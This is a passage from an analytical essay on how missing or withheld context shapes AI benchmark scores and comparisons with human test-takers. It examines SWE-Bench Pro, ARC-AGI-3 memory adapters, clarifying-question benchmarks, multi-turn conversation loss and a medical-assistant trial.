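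In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests used a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never gave, so a working solution with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others that the developers had fixed at the same time.

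Some models passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, so the missing context apparently came from its training. When nobody could infer the missing detail, a correct answer is better evidence of memory than of reasoning.

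### Adding the missing requirements to coding tasks

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes a later benchmark in which people tried to supply the missing context instead. They added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names that the tests required. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%, so about two thirds of the successes depended on the added text.

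Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow range of solutions. This probably explains much of the drop, but besides preventing unfair failures, the requirements also revealed parts of the solution. The people who wrote them drew on the reference solution and the tests, much as Huang's rewriters drew on the answer key. In one task, a model has to add Google Books as a data source for an online library. The requirements include the name of a new function, which nobody could guess. They also include an instruction to add new identifiers to a book's record without replacing the old ones, which a careful engineer might have worked out from the code.

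The additions didn't fix everything either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and engineers found 34.1% broken in a separate review. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

That estimate includes tasks whose tests were too lenient, which make a benchmark easier. It is also hard to reconcile with the best models' score of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those 80 points came from broken tasks. Lenient tests were the main fault in only 4.1% of tasks by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers', so they can't explain all 10 points. The models must have passed some tasks with faults that should have made passing harder, perhaps through lucky guesses or memory, or because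 the auditors were too strict.

### What such a percentage measures

A figure such as 16%, 38% or 60% covers both details that the question should have stated and details that a competent person would infer. The name "get_annotation" is an example of the first kind, and the game in the player's picture is an example of the second. Rewriting a question to include either kind can raise a model's score, and the size of the gain doesn't show which kind was missing.

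Auditors of coding tasks have begun to separate model errors from gaps in the task descriptions. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI gave its investigating agents each project's code so that they could tell real underspecification from ambiguity that nearby code resolves. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for faults in solutions that have already passed a benchmark's tests. If a solution violates a requirement that follows from the task and the project's documented behavior, the system counts this against the model. If the description leaves it unclear whether the requirement exists, the system can record a defect in the description instead.

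Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary isn't always sharp. In one task, a user can choose an output file by typing its name after a colon. The description doesn't specify what should happen if the file's name itself contains a colon. The reference solution handles this case, but many of the models' solutions don't. Yao and colleagues treat the omission as a fault in the description, though an experienced programmer might have thought of the case unprompted.

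If a missing fact makes a question faulty, the benchmark's maintainers can add the fact, accept every defensible answer, drop the question or let the model ask for what it needs. If a competent person could supply the missing fact, as with the car wash question, the question should stay as it is, because supplying that fact is part of what it tests.

One way to separate the faulty questions from the reasonable ones would be to give the flagged questions, unaltered, to people who know the subject. If they independently settle on the same reading of a question, a model should probably be able to fill in the missing context too. Huang and colleagues didn't run this test, so their range of 16% to over 60% can't be divided this way.

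## What human test-takers are given and what they bring

Testing people can help decide whether a question is fair to models, but only if both start with the same context. People in experiments often get instructions and practice first, and they bring a lifetime of experience. Models often get only the question. Part of any difference in their scores may come from what each had beforehand.

### Nested sentences, with and without training

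In the sentence "The dogs that the farmer near the gates feeds are hungry", "feeds" has to agree with "farmer" and "are" with "dogs". A reader must remember "dogs" through the clause about the farmer and not let the plural "gates" affect "feeds". Many linguists consider the ability to nest clauses like this a hallmark of human language.

Lakretz and colleagues (2022) tested eight language models on such sentences in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* The models almost always got the inner verb right when it immediately followed its subject ("the farmer feeds"). When three words separated the two, the models chose the wrong one of two verb forms more than half the time, which is worse than chance. People had handled the longer sentences more reliably in an earlier experiment, so the models' grasp of syntax looked brittle by comparison.

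In an earlier comparison of how people and language models handle nested sentences, the people received instructions and training before the test, but the models did not. *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) therefore gave large models a short prompt with example sentences, which contained much less material than the human training. With this prompt, the models made fewer errors than the people had. They also handled sentences nested more deeply than any in the human experiment.

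The models probably learned something about the task from the examples, for instance that the text would consist of elaborate but grammatical sentences. But the examples didn't contain the answers to the test sentences, so they revealed less than a prompt stating that a car has to be at the car wash. The argument that the models had a hidden competence is therefore stronger here than it was for the car wash question.

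The same reply applies to the people, whose training could also have taught them the task. Lampinen's reanalysis of the human data suggests that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. If so, the human scores partly reflect what people learned during the experiment, and the models in the original comparison had no chance to learn in this way. This undermines the conclusion that people process nested sentences more reliably than models, though it doesn't show that the two process them in the same way.

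### Familiar objects in a video game

Researchers can give people and models the same instructions. They can't remove what people already know, but they can make that knowledge useless and measure how much worse people do. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues did this with a simple game in which a small figure crosses platforms and ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, collects a key and then reaches a door. They asked players to finish as quickly as possible but didn't tell them the goal.

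The researchers then made new versions that hid or changed something familiar but kept the shortest route to the door the same. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version.

| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Climbing a ladder takes an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain colored blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
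| Textures like those of platforms and ladders fill the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures fill the empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects, with decoy blocks everywhere else | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of this visual information is hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Two further versions, one with the screen turned on its side and one with the arrow keys reversed, took people close to three minutes.

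In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people did. The rule that the door needs a key is hidden, and people had evidently been inferring it from how the objects looked. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. If the 20-minute average covers only those who finished, it understates the difficulty.

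Dubey and colleagues conclude that general knowledge matters more than specific knowledge. They rank the idea that distinct objects are worth exploring as most important, followed by the expectation that things that look alike behave alike. Knowing what a key or a ladder is for ranks lower. The times support this ranking less clearly than they seem to, because the versions that took 7.6 and 7.7 minutes each combined two changes. Replacing the objects with blocks added 2.5 minutes to the original game, and the decoys then added another 3.4. Filling the empty space added 2.9 minutes, and making every platform look different added another 2.9. Measured this way, the four kinds of knowledge matter about equally.

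The researchers also tested a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error from rewards. The full game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one with a robot and a princess. Forty people had finished this game in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. Another forty had needed about two minutes and 6,500 presses for a version with new textures that hid what the objects were. The program needed about 4 million actions for either version, because it had no prior knowledge of what the objects were in the first version either.

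In other versions of the small game, hiding the meanings of objects, the objects themselves, or what a player could walk on and climb made no significant difference to the program's performance. Making similar things look different nearly doubled the number of actions the program needed. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that similar images mean similar things, which the program brought to the game through the design of its neural network.

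They take the program's results as evidence that the redrawn screens weren't simply harder to look at. This is only partly convincing, because a screen can visually confuse people without hindering a program. They also averaged only five successful runs per version, which might not reveal a moderate slowdown.

The assumptions people bring can also mislead them. In another small game, rewards lay hidden in empty space, and reaching a princess ended the game. All 30 players assumed that she was the goal and went straight to her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. The princess was a surface cue, much like the short distance in the car wash question.

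### ARC-AGI-3, a test without instructions

Unlike Dubey's program, which started with no prior knowledge, a language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing. A fair test of how it handles unfamiliar tasks therefore has to remove familiar things for both people and the model. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded, released a set of games designed to do this. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the benchmark, explains the design.

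A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colors. On each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing moves between turns. The player knows which actions are available but has to discover what they do, what the shapes represent and how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is so easy that random moves sometimes solve it, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

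The designers ruled out letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They gave the games four-character codes because names might hint at the goal. Players can still rely on basic ideas about objects, shapes, gravity and bouncing, and about things that act with a purpose. The games therefore hide much of what Dubey and colleagues hid with their plain blocks, but leave the objects visible.

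The score depends on how many actions a player takes. According to ARC Prize, only inputs that affect the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes before each move. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. *VISTA* (2026), a study of models on the 25 public games, summarizes the other rules:

- A level completed in the baseline number of actions earns 100%.
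- Fewer actions earn up to 115%, and more actions earn partial credit.
- An unfinished level earns nothing.
- Later levels carry more weight, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of its levels that the player completed.

The best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, while people could solve every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public and counts a game as solvable if at least two of them beat it. The researchers dropped or revised games that people found too difficult. On the public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players succeeded in one game, but only two of 14 did in another.

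OpenAI later estimated from the published records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, far above any model in March but far below 100%. The baseline overstates human performance because its median excludes players who got stuck on a level. But it may also understate what people can do, because ARC Prize paid them $5 for each game solved, which gave them a reason to finish but no direct reason to save moves.

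### How memory changed the scores

ARC Prize says that people and models received the same information, including the general instructions and the list of actions. But they didn't have the same memory. A person who works out on the third move that a red block pushes blue ones still knows it on the fourth.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the standard test setup, the program through which its model GPT-5.6 Sol played. After every action, the setup discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest part.

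OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cutoff with compaction, which summarizes a long conversation instead of deleting its beginning. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The technology site The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its choice by arguing that official scores should use one standardized approach without provider-specific settings.

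By September, ARC Prize was reporting scores for two setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup, in which it chooses what to write down and carry forward, and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which keeps the hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. These runs used games that aren't public. In one adapter run, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

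GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, a score that ARC Prize's *Results* lists for November 17. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model used the adapter for this run and scored 70.3% with the standard setup. The leading models also rank differently under the two setups.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
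| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

(ARC Prize's list doesn't include the setup behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was presumably the adapter.) With the adapter, the four models score so close to the maximum that the test hardly separates them. Most of the differences in the first column therefore seem to come from how well each model manages with restricted memory, rather than from whether it can work out the games.

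Across reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra's standard score varied between 17.5% and 62.7%, while its adapter score stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%. Even with reasoning set to "none", the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If that setting leaves little hidden reasoning to preserve, most of that gain must have come from how the adapter handled the game's history.

### Whether the adapter carried knowledge of the games

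According to ARC Prize, the adapter keeps a model's reasoning and summarizes long conversations, which are general features that OpenAI also uses in its products. These features preserve only what comes from the model's own play, so the adapter can't tell the model what a shape represents or how to win. ARC Prize also leaves tools such as code execution and web search off by default and says it always declares exceptions.

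Other setups give the model more help. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 used a setup that people had built by hand, and scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The setup evidently contained strategies for the game its builders knew. Opus 4.6 must have been able to handle the grid and the controls to score 97.1%, so trouble reading the screen doesn't explain the 0%.

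In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues supplied a method instead of strategies for particular games. Their harness, or test setup, has a model write each game's rules as code, check the code against what has happened so far, and plan with it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored about 99% on the public games in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was at 13.3% with the standard setup. The method contains no facts about any game, but it tells the model how to discover them, much as Jo's STAR procedure told a model how to approach the car wash question. Zeng and colleagues also used the second model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, whereas the people in ARC Prize's tests had a single attempt.

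Whether the adapter is fair depends on what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure. ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should manage with the standard setup, where deciding what to write down is part of the challenge. OpenAI argues that tests should match the conditions in which people actually use its models, though it also has an interest in the higher score. If the aim is to find out whether a model can discover unstated rules and goals, OpenAI has the better case, because having a thought and remembering it later are separate abilities, and the human players were free to remember their earlier thoughts.

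Neither setup exactly reproduces the conditions people played under. People had no scratch pad, while even the standard setup gave models written notes. With the adapter, a model can keep a much fuller record of its play than most people could remember. People also saw the game as a picture, while OpenAI's models received each screen as text. *ARC-AGI-3* treats all of these as the same test because the information about the game is the same. That is true, but it leaves out what each player could do with the information.

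### Making the comparison fair

The size of the problem can be worked out when researchers have tested the model both ways. Let H be the human score, M₀ the model's score without some help that people had, and M₁ its score with that help. The apparent gap then splits into two parts:

H − M₀ = (H − M₁) + (M₁ − M₀)

On the public games, OpenAI's figures show GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 13.3 and the average human tester scoring 48, a gap of 34.7 points. When the model could keep its reasoning and a summary of its earlier play, its score rose by 25.0 points, which closed nearly three quarters of the gap and left 9.7 points. Some of those 25 points may come from the model having a better record of earlier play than people had, so the effect of withholding help that people did have could be smaller.

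The same calculation would work for instructions and examples, but it would be more informative if researchers also tested people without them. In the study of nested sentences, testing an untrained group would have shown how much the training helped. When that is impractical, researchers can at least report people's first answers separately from their later ones, as Lampinen's reanalysis did.

Practice is harder to equalize. ARC Prize let people play each game only once, but each person tried about nine games in a session and could get used to the format. In the standard setup, a model can't carry its notes from one game to the next. But it may have practiced during training on a scale that no person could match. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from an earlier ARC test that used numbers for colors. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt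 hadn't explained the code. ARC Prize believes that leading models had trained on so many similar puzzles that they hardly needed to adapt to new ones.

There is no comparable evidence about GPT-6 Astra and the new games, but the 25 public games have been available since the launch, and developers could write thousands more like them. Keeping games secret protects against memorized solutions, but less well against practice on similar games. A model's first results on a new kind of game are therefore the most comparable to people's first attempts.

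Researchers also need to state what the setup supplied, including memory, tools, advice on strategy and extra attempts. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't specify how the surrounding program manages memory, tools or planning. Two scores on the same games can therefore come from very different tests. For example, ARC Prize's list of results has GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July, using the standard setup, and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, using the adapter, in the same column. On the standard setup, GPT-6 scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise for two months.

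The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for announcing an era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9% score. The headline overstates the harness's role, because the adapter contained no information about the games and the model had to work out the rules itself. But a reader who sees only the higher score can't tell that GPT-6 Astra needed its provider's memory features to reach it, or that the average person in ARC Prize's tests would probably have scored much less than 100%.

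## Tests in which the model must find the missing context itself

A person who writes out the full context picks out the missing facts for the model and supplies them in one message, before the model has given any answer. Researchers can measure how much this work contributes to the score by leaving part of it to the model.

### Choosing which question to ask

In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) removed one needed value from each of many solvable problems and had models choose, from a list, the question that would supply it. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, we can't tell how many she has now without knowing how many she started with.

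Let x₀ be the number of eggs at the start, x₁ the number eaten and y the number left. The problem gives y = x₀ − x₁ and x₁ = 1. The model can ask for x₀, ask for x₁ or reply that no question is needed. Only asking for x₀ is right, because the problem already gives x₁ but not x₀. Now suppose we add that Janet started with twice as many eggs as Tom, so x₀ = 2x₂, where x₂ is the number Tom had. Asking for x₂ would then work too, and a model could find that question by working backward from y to x₀ to x₂. In the paper's terms, a variable is sufficient if its value, together with everything already given, determines y.

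The logic problems apply the same idea to rules about an imaginary person named Alice. The planning problems are about stacking blocks in as few moves as possible when the position of one block may be unknown. The table shows how often four models chose a right question when given no examples or special instructions.

| Model | Arithmetic as equations | Arithmetic in words | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
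| o1-preview | 98.0% | 91.3% | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 96.7% | 84.7% | 37.4% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 86.8% | 27.4% | 24.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.7% | 91.3% | 30.1% | 7.5% |

The paper's summary reports 40–50% accuracy for logic and planning, but only the best models reached that range. Part of the gap between arithmetic and the other two comes from the number of options, which averages three or four for arithmetic problems, about 38 for logic and 46 for planning. Still, a simple search program that looked up to ten steps ahead got 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems right.

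The researchers then kept only the problems that a model could solve once they had restored the missing value. The logic scores hardly changed. They conclude that a model can be good at solving problems and still bad at identifying what is missing. This check is weak for logic because a complete problem has only two possible answers, and a model needed to solve just one complete version of it. A model that guessed would have passed at least half the time, and GPT-4o passed on all 1,150 problems. The planning result is more convincing because a model had to produce a working plan. On the planning problems it could solve when complete, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking chose a right question 53.8% of the time.

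The models also rarely identified incomplete planning problems. When they could answer "not sure", Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did so in less than 5% of cases, although 41.8% of the problems lacked a necessary fact.

These tests ended in March 2025, and current models may do far better. The list of options also makes the task easier than in an ordinary conversation, where a model has to think of its own question.

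### Guessing or asking during a long task

An agent, a model that carries out many steps with software tools, can waste a lot of work on a wrong guess or annoy its user with constant questions. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *LHAW* by deleting information from tasks in three existing agent benchmarks.

A model splits each task description into pieces and rates each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 on how badly its loss would hurt an agent's performance (criticality) and on how easily an agent could guess it (guessability). The pieces with the highest value of criticality × (1 − guessability) are the best candidates for deletion. Pu and colleagues delete one or two pieces and have agents attempt the task several times. They call the deletion outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if the results vary, and benign if the agents reliably fill the gap. They discard cases in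 which the deletion creates a different task, as when "all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "all users".

Agents could ask questions of a simulated user, a model that had the original description and answered only questions about the deleted pieces. The table shows results for 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

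| Model | Complete task | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Questions in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | about 210 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | about 480 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | about 160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | about 190 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | about 140 |

(For Gemini 3 Pro, another table in the paper implies 77% with questions, but 72% fits its other figures.)

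The drop from the first column to the second is weak evidence about ordinary tasks, because Pu and colleagues chose tasks that three of these models could solve and drew half of the incomplete versions from those that agents had always failed. The third column is more informative. There, the user was always available and knew the answer, yet even Claude Opus 4.5 scored 22 points lower than on the complete tasks. Some of the models' questions were poor, and some missing facts never came up.

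GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking, but GPT-5.2 needed about two and a half times as many questions. But on coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent can often find what it needs in the code, GPT-5.2's score rose from 69% to 91% by asking, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and scored 79% either way.

Whether a question is worthwhile depends on its cost. Let p be the chance of success with a guess, q the chance after an answer, V the value of success and c the cost of the interruption. The agent should ask when

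(q − p)V > c

Pu and colleagues varied what Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions said about the user, though they didn't quantify the burden of interruptions. The gain here is the increase in average progress through the task, in percentage points.

| What the instructions said about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
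| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 |

With the very busy user, the gain is about 50 completed tasks, or two and a half questions per task. With no description, the agent asked 62 more questions and gained the equivalent of 20 more tasks, or about three questions per task. With the waiting user, it asked another 80 questions and gained only about seven more tasks, or nearly twelve questions per task. That last gain is small enough that it could be chance. If it is real, the extra questions make sense only for someone who would rather answer a dozen questions than have one more task fail.

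*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) is stricter because it also penalizes needless questions. An in-car assistant gets requests such as a drive to Paris when there are several routes. It should follow the driver's stored preferences if they settle the choice, as a preference for always taking the fastest route would, and ask the driver if they don't. It fails if it acts too early or asks for something it could have looked up. On 50 tasks of this type, GPT-5 succeeded at least once in three tries on 68% but all three times on only 36%. No model succeeded consistently on more than half.

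### Withdrawing an inference that stops working

Suppose someone says, "Stack three blue blocks in front of the existing blue blocks. Then stack two blocks to the left of the tower you just built." Most listeners would infer that the second stack should also be blue. Linguists call this inference cancelable because the speaker could add that those two blocks should be red without contradicting the earlier instructions. A good listener should also stop making such inferences with a speaker if they keep turning out to be wrong.

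Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested this with a building game and two imaginary speakers. Each speaker gives 20 instructions, and 12 of them omit a color or a number. Pia omits these details only when the context settles them. Lisa omits them just as often, but following the context gives the right structure in only four of the 12. After each attempt, the model is told which structure the speaker wanted.

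In one experiment, models built the structures and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In another, they could instead ask one question per instruction. The table covers only the instructions with a missing detail, except for the question counts, which are totals for each speaker.

| Model | Fall in confidence with Lisa | Followed the context: Pia, Lisa | Questions: Pia, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.6 | 98%, 79% | 0.25, 0 |
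| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 | 89%, 70% | 11.75, 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.1 | 92%, 92% | 8.5, 9.5 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini changed both what they built and their stated confidence. This helped only a little, because a model that stops relying on the context still has to guess which other color Lisa wants. Asking would have settled it, but no model's questions depended much on who was speaking. GPT-5.1 hardly ever asked, and Gemini asked about nearly every missing detail.

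We can work out what they should have done from the scoring rules. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5, so a competent builder who asks gets 5 points. A guess that is right with probability p gives 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average, which is more than asking gives only if p is above 75%. Following the context is always right with Pia and right a third of the time with Lisa. The best policy is therefore to ask Lisa about all 12 missing details and Pia about none, which would earn 340 points over the 40 instructions.

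The published averages imply about 225 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 185 for GPT-5.1 and 165 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A builder that ignored the difference between the speakers, always following the context and never asking anything, would have earned 240, more than any of the three models.

People in an earlier study with the same instructions did adapt their questions. The 40 who asked anything did so on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. The comparison is loose, because people lost no points for asking and got no answers, and the other half of the participants never asked.

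The models' later descriptions of the speakers correctly identified Pia as easier to follow but wrongly described Lisa as leaving out more. The difference was whether the context could fill the gaps in what each speaker said.

### Writing the situation behind a question

A model that understands what a question implies should also be able to describe a situation that would give the question a particular implied meaning. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tested both abilities by keeping a question's wording fixed and changing the situation. "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a stern father says it to a daughter who is playing video games. When a panicked student asks her classmates the same question, it implies that she hasn't finished her own homework.

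GPT-4o wrote most of the test. For each of 300 questions, it received an intention, such as scolding or expressing regret, and wrote a situation that would give the question that meaning. It also wrote the comment the speaker was implying. Other models and people then read the question and the situation and chose among five possible comments. A comment counted as correct if at least four of five people had chosen it.

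On 400 hard cases, OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 12 models with 67%, GPT-4o got 62%, and people averaged 88%. (The paper's introduction gives 76% for GPT-4o, which conflicts with its table of results.) The gap probably exaggerates the models' weakness, because the researchers chose these cases partly for disagreement between models and people. The answer key also required at least four of five people to agree, so the people who set it would average 80% or higher. On the full dataset, GPT-4o got 82%.

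Many errors came from reading too much into the situation, which is the opposite of the mistake a model makes when it answers "walk" to the car wash question. In one example, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one struggling with groceries whether they need help carrying them. People took this as a friendly offer, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

Arai and Ren compared GPT-4o's writing with people's by having 16 people write situations for 64 combinations of question and intention. Raters found the two sets of situations about equally sensible and equally faithful to the intention. People's situations more reliably led readers to the intended comment. Raters judged GPT-4o's situations more novel for 37% of the combinations and people's more novel for 22%, with no clear preference for most of the rest.

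To make "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" an insult, one person wrote that a husband asks his wife this after a failed home-cooked meal. GPT-4o wrote that an adult child "mockingly" asks a parent after seeing a messy dining area. The word "mockingly" makes the tone clear, whereas the husband could be mocking his wife or consoling her. The person left out context that the reader needed, as people often do when they question a model.

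Arai and Ren conclude that models are better at writing such situations than at interpreting them, but their results support this only weakly. In an ordinary sample, people chose the comment GPT-4o had intended 81% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o matched people's choices when it was the reader. Writing is also the easier task, because the model starts from the meaning and can invent a situation to fit it.

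### The same facts in several messages

People often add context bit by bit during a conversation. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects models by splitting complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. One instruction was to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user starts with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then reveals at most one more piece per message.

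Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and loses 8 to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours to reach 60. A model that has been given the 20 an hour and the target of 60, but not yet the melting rate, may answer three hours. It then has to abandon that answer when it is given the melting rate.

The experiment compares three conditions: the original instruction, its reworded pieces listed in one message, and the same pieces spread over a conversation. By the end of the conversation, the model has the same facts as in the other two conditions. The list controls for the effect of the rewording. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, models kept 95% of their original performance with the list but lost 39% on average in conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, got 90% of the math problems right with the original instruction, 89% with the list and 64% in conversation.

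(The 39% is an average of relative losses. The paper's introduction also describes a drop from 90% to 65%, which is a relative loss of only 28%.)

Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times to separate a model's best results from its consistency. Scores near the top of the models' range fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but much less reliably. The researchers attribute this mainly to the models answering early, based on assumptions, and then failing to give up those answers.

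A further test supports that explanation. When the user restated every piece in a final message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 77%, but it was 91% when the conversation began with the same list. Something in the earlier conversation was evidently still lowering the score. Someone who has just supplied a missing fact after a wrong answer may therefore do better to start a new conversation with everything in one message. Jo's follow-up question about the car did fix nearly every wrong answer, but it directly identified the mistake.

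The effect is smaller in newer models but hasn't disappeared. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python programming tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with models that search documents before answering. Most did worse in conversation, but at least one did nearly as well. Some systems lost accuracy as soon as the question became a set of conversational clues. Others found the evidence they needed but failed to use it in later messages.

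Researchers disagree about the remedy. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to a mismatch between what users express and what models understand, and argues that larger models alone won't fix it. Its solution adds a second model that rewrites the user's messages as an explicit instruction, as a person does when writing a full-context version. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models to respond to the scattered pieces as they would to the complete instruction. The small models they trained, with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, reached 92–100% of their performance on complete instructions. So at least for small models, the weakness is largely a matter of training, and training can reduce it without a separate rewriting step.

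### When members of the public supply the facts

The simulated user in these experiments always has the relevant facts and reveals them when needed, but a sick person may not know which symptoms matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial at Oxford with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, chose the care the patient needed on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind that choice.

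The trial had four arms, with 600 responses in each. Participants in three arms consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the control arm used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or a health website. Doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario and listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave each model the complete scenarios directly.

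| Model | Right level of care, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned to participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right level of care about as often as the control group did, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

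The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when they had the complete scenario, but in only about 69% of the conversations. This 26-point drop seems to have happened partly because people left things out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the person mentioned more symptoms later.

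Participants lost at least another 34 points between the conversation and their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were right, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the correct suggestions. More complete descriptions of the symptoms would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

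The models were clearly partly at fault. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The comparison between the models alone and the participants is somewhat uneven. An answer counted as right if it included any condition on the doctors' list. This favors long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The participants were also only imagining an illness. The trial took place between August and October 2024, so the models it tested are now more than two years old, and no one seems to have repeated it with current models.

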